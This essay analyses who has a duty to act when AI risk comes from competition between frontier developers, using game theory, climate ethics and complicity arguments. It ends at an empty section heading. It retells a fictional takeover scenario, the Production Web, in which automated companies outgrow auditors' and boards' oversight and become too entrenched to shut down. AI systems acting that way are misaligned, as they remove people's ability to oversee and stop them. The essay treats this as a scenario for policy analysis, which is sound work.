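# Who has a duty to act when AI risk comes from competition

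## What structural risk is, and what a duty to act would be

Structural risk arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors, and a change in one person's or one system's behaviour would not have prevented it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the usual example is competition. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each has reason to release its next model before its rivals do. Safety testing takes time and money. A company that spends more on it may lose customers and investors to one that spends less, so they may all take risks that none would have taken without rivals. States that see AI as a source of military or economic strength face similar pressure. Harm can result even if nobody wants it and every AI system does exactly what its makers intended.

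In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked a panel of 272 specialists to judge 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competition that pushes developers or states to release unsafe systems tied for the highest expected severity. On average, the panel put the chance that it would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent, where catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses. The estimate fell to about 7 per cent when the panel assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. These figures are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues point out that a high estimate has more room to fall. Still, the panel evidently thought that action could reduce the risk. Whether anyone has a duty to act is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what "structural"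 means.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, introduced the idea to AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically (for example, to make fake videos for political disruption), and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways (for example, when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings). Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so lead to policies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, punishment for culprits, and more reliable software. They wanted analysts to look further back, at the environment in which people make their decisions.

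Their test is whether the risk would have been lower if the agent closest to the harm had behaved differently. If a malicious user had lacked the motive or the access, or if a careless engineer had been more patient, harm would have been much less likely. In many other situations, they wrote, the level of risk would stay basically the same. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

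One of their two cases comes from 1914. The European powers planned to move their armies by rail, on interlocking schedules that forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. The historian Paul Ham, in *War by train timetable*, describes the result as a logistical race in which the country that got the most men and supplies to the front soonest had the advantage. When one side's trains left, that would provoke the other side to send its own. The railways worked as their builders intended and nobody misused them, yet on this account they helped to turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war.

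Historians disagree about whether it happened this way, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that the timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen; Ham notes that stopping the trains was hard but technically possible. Diplomatic historians were still debating "war by timetable" a century later, in an H-Diplo/ISSF forum (2017). One argument made there was that the Germans were reacting to Russian moves more than many historians allow, and that the Russians and French knew what risks they were running. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016), historians have shifted between emphasizing long-term features of international politics and emphasizing the decisions of the last weeks of peace. The disagreement matters for the test because, if the choices of July 1914 were really open, particular ministers could have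 lowered the risk a great deal, and the railways are a poor example of a situation in which they could not.

In the other case, in March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

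The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), nine months after their article, and its findings complicate the article's account. The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time the software registered an imminent collision, its braking system could not handle the situation. Uber had designed the system to rely on the human operator to step in at that point, without emergency braking. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.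 It also found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

So the crash fits the one-agent test badly. The operator could probably have changed the outcome, and so could the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", but that chain was inside one organisation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's reading is more convincing as a claim about crashes of this type. The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and a different operator might have become distracted too. Even then, Uber could reduce the risk without waiting for its competitors. After the crash it kept the Volvo systems available during automated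 driving, which the NTSB credited with making the tests safer. Competition may explain why a company took a risk that it could have refused.

Later writers have tended to loosen the concept. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post that Sam Clarke wrote in collaboration with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure mainly as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, brings in feedback loops and asymmetries of power, and concludes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. That is probably true, and useful for finding causes. But the narrow, counterfactual definition is better for working out who could have acted, because a single company may still be able to easily remove a risk that has structural underpinnings.

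### Whether "structural" means that nobody is at fault

Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer, adopted the category in a plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Dafoe is a co-author. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes (it causes harm without knowing) and structural risks. It defines structural risks in three different ways. An overview chart describes them as harms from multi-agent dynamics "where no single agent is at fault". The main text defines them as harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. A later chapter describes them as harms that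 no human or AI intends, and whose causes stretch over so long a period that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract them.

Fault is a moral judgment, separate from the causal question of what would have prevented a harm. Two companies that knowingly cut corners may both be at fault even though neither could have averted the disaster alone. The remark about time also fits poorly with a race between developers. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues treat it as plausible that powerful AI arrives by 2030, and that progress then speeds up until people have very little calendar time to react.

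Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them out of their plan. They say that the category is much bigger than the others, that each risk in it often needs its own approach, and that a developer can do less about these risks because the remedy often requires new norms or institutions. They still expect techniques for aligning AI systems to be useful to regulators, and they hope to build consensus on safety standards to prevent "a potential race to the bottom". They exclude structural risks because these are hard for a developer to address, and they do not argue that a developer has no obligations here.

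Rohin Shah, the plan's first author, had noticed the word's moral overtones two years earlier, in a dispute on the forum LessWrong. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI researcher Krueger (2023) argued that the large majority of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger objected that calling such a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Krueger also rejected the term "misuse", because hardly anybody wants to destroy the world. Most people, in Krueger's view, are just somewhat selfish and will trade a little of everyone's safety for a large personal benefit.

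Many of the replies were about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, could not see how it excused anyone, since people are often blamed for accidents, and the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Seb Farquhar thought the two sides were compatible and described Krueger's scenarios as negligence, which lies between accident and misuse. Shah replied that "accident" sounds like an accusation when a product goes wrong, as with Boeing and the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but kept "structural" because it was often the more accurate description. Krueger worried that without the term people would conclude that developers need only be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

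Krueger is right that the incentives are part of the explanation. Shah is right that readers take the word to mean that no one is to blame, but that doesn't follow from the incentives. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* pointed to the grades of culpability that lawyers use, which run from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance one should have known about) to pure accident. A company that races knowing that racing adds to the danger falls somewhere in the middle of that scale, and it is not obviously less culpable because four other companies are doing the same.

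### Cause, blame and duty

Distinguishing at least three senses of "responsible" resolves much of the disagreement. A person may be responsible for a harm because they caused it. They may also be to blame for a wrong already done, which usually depends on what they knew and intended. The third sense is a duty to act, which is an obligation to help reduce a risk. An actor may have this duty without being to blame for the risk.

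The Tempe investigation happens to keep these apart. The NTSB names causes, since that is its job. Federal regulations keep it from assigning fault or blame, and US law prevents litigants from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Then it tells people what to do next. Its recommendations went to Uber, to the state of Arizona, to the federal road safety regulator and to an association of motor vehicle administrators. The last two do not appear in its statement of causes at all. They were in a position to make the next crash less likely, and for a recommendation that was enough. (A recommendation is weaker than a duty, of course, but it faces in the same direction.)

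Saeri and colleagues also split responsibility in three, but they include capability and leave out blame. Their components are obligation (the actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (it has the skills and resources), and causal influence (it contributes to the harm). Their experts rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks, and members of the public as minimally or moderately responsible. One rating covered all three components, so a high score for developers could mean that they ought to act, that they are able to, or that they contribute to the harm. Saeri and colleagues add that, without outside constraints, the actors who scored highest have structural reasons not to act.

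Ability matters because of the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant. If someone is unable to do a thing, they have no duty to do it. A bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, but may still have a duty to throw a rope or shout for a swimmer, because being unable to do one thing does not remove other duties. Nor does the principle excuse people who could act but would find it very burdensome. A well-known hard case is the debtor who gambles away the money and then pleads that repayment is impossible. Many people feel that this plea should not succeed.

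By definition, better behaviour by one frontier developer would not have prevented a structural harm, so the principle implies that no developer can have a duty to prevent one alone. The conclusion that nobody has any duty at all needs further premises. One is that a developer which cannot prevent the harm cannot reduce the risk either. DeepMind's main definition does not establish this. Suppose one company's restraint would cut the chance of a disaster from 10 per cent to 9. The company could not reliably have prevented the disaster, but its restraint would still have done a great deal of good. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is more demanding, because one developer's better behaviour must leave the level of risk roughly unchanged. Whether real competition between developers meets that test is an empirical question. Another premise is that the developer can do nothing to change what its rivals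 do.

### Restraint and racing as two games

Two small games show what hangs on that last premise. In each, developers A and B choose at the same time whether to restrain themselves or to race. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is by the developer's own lights, A's first and B's second, and higher is better. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
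| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to show restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing, so A should race. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, so A should still race. The same holds for B. Both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred joint restraint, which gives them 3 each.

In the assurance game, which some authors call a trust dilemma, only the rewards in the case where at least one developer restrains and the other does too, or races alone, are different:

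| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A lone racer now does worse than it would under joint restraint, perhaps because the accident it risks would ruin it along with everyone else. A should still race if it expects B to race, since a payoff of 2 is better than 1, but it should restrain if it expects B to restrain, since 4 is better than 3. Joint restraint and a race between both sides are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by departing from them alone.

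If B promises to restrain in the prisoner's dilemma, the promise gives A no reason to do the same. Even if A believes it, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. B faces the same payoffs, so B has no reason to keep the promise. In the assurance game, a promise that A believes changes A's best reply from racing to restraint. A doesn't need to be certain. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point however likely B is to restrain.

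Talk alone may not be enough even in the assurance game. A developer that secretly means to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to believe its promise to restrain, just as an honest developer would. Verification can help by giving A grounds for putting *p* above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 on anyone who races alone would cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 from joint restraint, and the developers would then be playing an assurance game.

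Neither table settles what a developer ought to do, because the numbers represent only what each developer wants and leave out everyone outside the two companies who would suffer in a disaster. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma can still choose restraint, though it would be worse off than if it raced. The tables do show which actions might lead the rival to choose restraint too. Unilateral restraint, meaning restraint without any assurance that rivals will do the same, won't stop a self-interested rival from racing in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, it may start a chain of restraint if the rival sees it in time and expects it to last.

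Writers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to attack it, and cautions that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the particular numbers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous to the winner that a trust dilemma describes it better. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, argues that the answer depends on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be compared with the prize for winning, so the same two rivals could move from one game to the other as their beliefs change. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk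 of disaster is low. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve. At risk levels in between, the firms could settle into either.

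## The argument that nobody is obliged to act

A developer that races because its rivals race can defend itself in a way that is harder to answer than it first sounds. It has broken no rule, its rivals would have gone ahead without it, and nobody was in charge of the race. The full defence has four premises:

1. No actor in the competition has done anything wrong.
2. No actor could lower the risk by restraining itself alone.
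3. Nobody has a duty to do what would achieve nothing.
4. The competitors taken together are not an agent, and only agents can have duties.

Therefore, nobody has a duty to reduce the risk.

The actors include states as well as companies. The first premise matters because people who wrongly create a danger usually have to help remove it, whatever anyone else does. If nobody has done wrong, nobody has a duty of that kind. The second and third premises together rule out a duty to hold back unilaterally, and the fourth rules out a duty held by the group as a whole.

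### Harm without a wrongdoer

In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) classify the ways AI could harm a whole society according to who is accountable. If a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology, the categories depend on what that group expected and intended. Harms with no such group belong to a category called diffusion of responsibility. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage.

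They also tell a fictional story, the Production Web, which is probably the strongest support for the first premise. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing software companies use it to build assistants for managers. The assistants can do almost all of a manager's job. One company adds a version that can do engineering, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Prices fall, life gets better in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Some companies keep human workers on principle, but they can't match their automated competitors' prices. Eventually almost every company has either fully automated or closed.

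Automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. They pursue profit, size, market share and status, a mix of goals their software learned by imitating human business leaders. Auditors cannot follow the companies' activities, and even their boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone is certain that they do not, their facilities are too secure and too necessary to shut down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity has to decide when and how to stop them by force, if it still can.

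Hardly anyone in this story does anything people would ordinarily call wrong. Managers buy useful software, and firms cut their prices. Critch and Russell say that competitive pressure in the story led people to hand over control gradually, and that people could not agree on when to slow down or by how much.

Their category is weaker than the first premise. They say that nobody is uniquely or primarily accountable, which leaves room for many people to be partly accountable. Since they ask about knowledge and intention only where there is a unified group, a race among five companies could count as diffusion of responsibility even if all five knew of the danger and did not care. A single company that behaved like this would count as wilfully indifferent instead. They also do not conclude that nobody has to act. They want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and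 they want some institution to watch for harmful paths that "no individual company might be responsible for preventing". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) likewise write that responsibility for systemic risks becomes diffuse, and conclude that traditional ways of holding people accountable are inadequate.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a similar story into an argument that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not function without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human oversight will lose to one that does not. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens.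 No AI system has to seek power for any of this to happen. Those who resist the pressure, they write, "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Companies that profit from the change can also use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which may weaken the institutions that might have stopped them.

This is a strong case for the second premise as well as the first, but it rests on a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that these scenarios share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled or governments interrupted it, some of the companies that resisted might survive.

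The first premise also fits the managers in the Production Web better than it fits frontier developers. The managers had no good reason to expect a catastrophe, but the people who run frontier developers discuss the possibility in public, so they cannot claim ignorance. They have a better defence if stopping would make no difference.

### The Sunday driver

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended this kind of view about climate change. He surveyed the moral principles that might oblige an individual to cut greenhouse gas emissions and concluded that no defensible one does. His test case is someone who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun.

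The obvious principle is that people should not harm others. *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, a university teaching outline, sets out Sinnott-Armstrong's reply. Global warming will happen even if the driver stays at home, and it would not happen if nobody else emitted much, so the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. He recognises that an act can do harm without being either. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with someone inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth who joins in still helps to cause the death. He explains that the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual. People say that a match caused a fire, and not the oxygen, because striking a match is unusual and the presence of oxygen is not. The Sunday driver intends no harm and is doing something very common.

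He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river already in flood. Pouring in cyanide would be different, because somebody downstream might drink the molecules you added. Greenhouse gases are harmless in small amounts, and nobody can trace a storm or a heatwave to one person's drive. He also rejects the principle that it is wrong to join a group whose members cause harm together. In his example, passengers at an airport talk so loudly that some people miss their flights. He thinks one more person does nothing wrong by joining in if the others are going to talk loudly anyway. This is close to what philosophers call the replacement argument, the claim that an act is permissible because someone else would do it anyway.

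The argument depends on its third premise, that there is no duty to do what would achieve nothing. Budolfson, another philosopher, defends a careful version of it: if you know that a course of action would be both costly and futile, you are not required to take it. That is hard to deny. Nobody has to swim through a freezing sea to rescue someone who has already drowned. Slowing down to invest in safety is clearly costly for a frontier developer, which, as Saeri and colleagues point out, pays for it directly while the benefits go to society at large. But Budolfson's version applies only to people who *know* that the effort would be futile, so a developer that only suspects this cannot rely on it.

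One could try to base a duty on something other than results, by arguing that the driver sets a bad example or displays a vice. Skjerve and Lavik (2019), replying to Sinnott-Armstrong, find such arguments unappealing because they leave out the real reason for wanting people to pollute less, to minimise the harm from global warming. The same seems true of AI. If restraint had no effect on the danger, it would be odd to insist on it for the sake of the developer's character. So much of the argument depends on whether the second premise is true.

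The comparison between developers and drivers fails here because there are hundreds of millions of drivers and only a handful of frontier developers. Galvin and Harris (2014) cite a study in which seven countries account for 63 per cent of contributions to observed warming before 2005, and the United States alone for 20 per cent. A frontier developer's share of frontier AI is more like a country's share of emissions than a driver's. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) restate the case for the driver. One objection they consider is that the drive has negative expected value, since even a tiny chance of serious harm might outweigh the fun. This objection is more serious against a developer, because neither the chance nor the harm need be tiny.

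The developer is more like the sixth person pushing the car. If it steps back, the other five may still push the car over. But Sinnott-Armstrong's reasons for excusing the driver don't excuse this person, and they don't obviously excuse the developer either. Building the world's most capable AI models is highly unusual. The developer does not intend harm, but the teaching outline raises a good objection to excusing it on that ground. Someone who pushed the car for exercise, knowing that a person was inside, would surely share responsibility for the death.

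Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks that governments, especially the United States, must deal with climate change, and that individuals must press them to do it. Similarly, if a bridge is unsafe, the government ought to repair it. A citizen has no duty to fill in one crack, even if the bridge would be safe once everyone had filled in one, but should urge the government to act. He would rather enjoy the Sunday drive while campaigning for a law against it than stay at home and do nothing more. The four-premise argument therefore needs a further assumption, that restraint is the only thing an actor could do. An actor whose restraint would be useless might still be able to campaign or negotiate.

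The teaching outline asks whether the same reasoning would excuse political inaction, since one letter to a politician changes policy about as little as one drive changes the climate. This is a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong's view of citizens, but much less of one if the view is applied to frontier developers, whose executives can get a meeting with a minister.

### What developers say about stopping alone

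Anthropic, one of the leading frontier developers, has adopted a version of the second premise. Its paper *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, deals with AI systems that do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The day after the paper came out in June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause just as the company, valued at almost a trillion dollars, prepared to sell shares to the public.

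A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, claims that a single laboratory's pause would accomplish little, and quotes Favaro and Clark in support. Their own claim is more guarded. They write that it would be good for the world to have the *option* to slow or pause. One laboratory could pause immediately, they say, but this would accomplish "much less" than a coordinated pause, because "it would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

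The third premise excuses only those whose restraint would achieve nothing, but "much less" and "little" both mean more than nothing. The remark is also about a developer in the lead. If a company in fourth place pauses, the front-runner stays the same, and the effect on the race depends on how closely the others were watching the company that paused. If the leader pauses, whether the change of leader matters depends on how careful the next company is and how far behind it was.

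Anthropic also makes a stronger claim, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. If so, a careful developer might even have a duty to stay ahead. A company that is about to sell shares has an obvious interest in believing this. The claim may still be true, but that interest is a reason to want evidence about how quickly rivals catch up and what they do after catching up.

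Anthropic adds that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is close to a conditional commitment, which is a promise to restrain oneself if and only if named others do too, but Anthropic states an expectation rather than a promise and doesn't name the other developers. It sees verification as the main obstacle. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that kept going in secret could take the lead.

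In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview from the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But such assurance wouldn't change either company's choice in a true prisoner's dilemma, so Martin is describing something closer to an assurance game. If the companies mean what they say, each would prefer joint restraint to winning but lacks a reason to trust the other.

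Their employees have taken a similar position. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement says that industry, government and society may need to buy time, but that competition puts every company and country under strong pressure not to slow down alone. It also says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They make no request of their employers and do not yet ask the government to slow development.

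"Employees" is slightly misleading here, because the signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Some of the people with the most power to slow a company down were therefore asking a government to help make it possible for everyone to slow down together.

The statement is good evidence that restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage, since the signatories feel the pressure themselves, but weaker evidence that restraint is futile, which they don't claim. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Being unwilling is different from being unable, and neither shows that stopping would have no effect. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the laboratories to start designing coordination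 mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. He evidently thinks developers can do something useful in the meantime.

### Why the group seems to have no duty

If no developer has a duty to stop alone, perhaps all of them together have a duty to stop. Together they could make a difference, but it is hard to say who "they" are.

Many philosophers hold that only agents can have duties, because whoever has a duty must be able to understand what it demands, weigh that against other considerations and act on it. A company can do this, since its directors make decisions and its staff carry them out, and so can a government. Rival AI developers are an unorganised group, meaning that they could prevent a harm together but have no shared procedure for deciding or acting. The AI industry has no board that could vote to slow down, so on this view the industry as a whole cannot have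 a duty to do so.

On this view the sentence must mean something else, perhaps that each developer ought to slow down, in which case the second and third premises apply again. Or it may mean only that it would be good if they all did, but many things would be good without anyone having a duty to bring them about. If every set of people who could jointly do some good had a duty to do it, there would be absurdly many duties. The red-haired residents of Oslo could probably pay for a new hospital together, but they have not failed in a duty as a group by never discussing it.

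Sinnott-Armstrong's bridge example raises a further difficulty. Even when a government, which is clearly an agent, neglects its duty, that duty does not necessarily pass to each citizen. So even if the developers have a collective duty, someone still has to explain what each of them must do about it.

The fourth premise is weak because unorganised people can organise. The red-haired residents of Oslo would first have to find one another, but the heads of the frontier developers already know one another, and each runs an organisation that can negotiate and sign contracts.

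### Being obliged and being able

The claim that nobody is able to reduce the risk is easily confused with the claim that nobody is obliged to. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. This is a claim about ability, or at least about present knowledge, and they go on to propose ways to slow or avert the process. Anyone who uses that statement to excuse doing nothing is adding a moral claim of their own.

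To show that nobody is able, one would need the second premise, plus the facts that the competitors cannot reach and keep an agreement and that no government or other outsider can impose restraint on them. It doesn't matter here whether anyone has done wrong or whether groups can have duties. The fourth premise doesn't help, because people who do not form an agent can still all do the same thing, just as the passengers at the airport could all lower their voices.

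The argument that nobody is obliged to act depends on all four premises and on the assumption that restraint is the only thing each actor could do. It can succeed even if the actors are able to reduce the risk together. For example, the passengers are able to fix the noise together, but on Sinnott-Armstrong's view none of them does wrong by talking.

A shorter argument for the same conclusion is that nobody can reduce the risk, and "ought implies can". This argument only partly succeeds, because even if nobody can reduce the risk now, somebody may still have a duty to make it possible to do so. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government for roughly this, on the grounds that the world lacks the tools to slow down and that someone should build them.

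People who think that somebody does have a duty to act reject different parts of the argument:

| Who has the duty | What this view rejects |
|---|---|
| Each developer | That taking part in a dangerous race is no wrong, or that a developer may do whatever its rivals would do anyway |
| The members of a group that could organise itself | That the lack of a shared procedure settles the matter, since each member can help to create one |
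| The industry, acting by agreement | That each developer must choose between racing and restraint alone, since it can offer restraint on condition that others join |
| States | That no single actor can lower the risk, since a government is an agent and can restrain every developer under its authority |
| International institutions | That competing states must remain unorganised, since they can set up a body to decide and act for them |

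States also compete with one another, and anyone who places the duty on them has to account for this. A government that restrains its own companies may fear that a foreign rival will take the lead, which is the same worry Anthropic has about pausing alone.

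## The view that each developer keeps its own duties

Even if restraint by one frontier developer would change nothing, it doesn't follow that the developer may do whatever its rivals do. Some of its duties may not depend on affecting the race, and it can fulfill several of them without falling behind. People who deny this usually rely on the replacement argument, which philosophers were already criticizing in the 1970s.

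### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams published the standard example in 1973, in a critique of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever has the best consequences overall. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. His wife works to support them, which strains the family. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would go to a man with no scruples who would probably push the research along faster. The colleague wants George to take the job partly because he is alarmed about this other man.

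The colleague claims that someone else would do the work anyway, and also that George's refusal would make things worse. Developers use both versions of the argument, saying that a lone pause would accomplish little and that it would let the least cautious company catch up.

A utilitarian would readily say that George should take the job, because his family gains, the weapons arrive later, and his distaste is just one more thing to weigh. Williams doubted that this was the right answer and was sure that it was not obviously right. He argued that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then be responsible for what the more zealous man would do in his place, and would have to abandon his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans made that the way to get the best overall outcome. Williams called this an attack on integrity.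 He thought that each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do.

Two years later Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, discussed the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He began with a scientist who takes a weapons job because someone equally competent would otherwise take it, and pointed out that a hired assassin could say the same. Glover was more sympathetic than Williams to judging acts by their results, but he thought that people often miscalculate those results. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover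 concluded that each bandit should count himself responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

That doesn't settle the scientist's case. If one bandit stays at home and the others eat his share, the villagers still get no lunch. For cases like this, Glover looked to side effects, such as how the job changes the person who takes it and how one person's taking part makes it easier for the next. He was wary of Solzhenitsyn's stronger view that a person should refuse to let evil into the world through himself even if it will come anyway, because someone who refuses when refusal helps nobody may care too much about his own purity. Williams answered this charge in 1976. He said, in effect, that a person who refuses out of horror at the weapons is thinking about the weapons, and that only a person who refuses in order to admire his own purity is self-indulgent. So if every side effect favoured the job,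 Glover would have little objection left, but Williams would still think the scientist entitled to turn it down.

Williams's defence suits a researcher deciding whether to join a frontier developer better than it suits the developer, because a company seems to have no integrity apart from the convictions of the people in it. Glover's accounting is more useful for companies, because it exposes a weakness in their excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. If George declines the job at the weapons laboratory, somebody else fills the vacancy. But when an AI company slows down, it leaves no vacancy for a rival to fill. Its rivals carry on with their own work, perhaps with some of its customers and staff, and don't build its next model in addition to their own.

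The assassin's excuse also fails for a reason that has little to do with total harm. His victim has a claim against whoever kills him, even if a second assassin was waiting. If a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the people who die have a similar claim against the developer, even if a rival's model would have helped just as much. Speeding up the race is more like taking one bean from every bowl. The replacement argument has some force against complaints about a developer's pace, but much less against complaints about the safety of its own products.

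### Complicity without a common plan

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher of law Christopher Kutz tried to explain why taking part in a harm can be wrong even if it makes no difference. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and the city would have burned the same with one fewer. Kutz held that each crewman is still accountable for the destruction, because people who intentionally do their part in a group's act are accountable for what the group does, whatever their part adds.

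Rival developers don't fit this account well. A navigator over Dresden meant to contribute to the raid and relied on the other crews to do the same, whereas each developer means to win and would be pleased if the others dropped out. Marathon runners compete and still share a project because they have all agreed to hold a race, but nobody organised the competition between developers. Kutz recognised the same problem with pollution by people who have no common plan, and could find only a weaker kind of accountability there, based on the polluters' shared way of life. Developers hire from the same small pool of people and raise money from many of the same investors, which could be called a shared way of life, but that seems a weak basis for holding one of them to account for another's recklessness.

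Complicity does explain individual responsibility inside a company. A researcher who thinks the company is behaving recklessly but keeps working on its next model is taking part in a joint project, and is still responsible even if the team would manage without one person. Complicity also applies to what rival companies do together. If several developers pay the same trade association to defeat a safety law, each shares responsibility for the defeat, even if the association would have won without that developer's money.

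### When the whole trade lags behind

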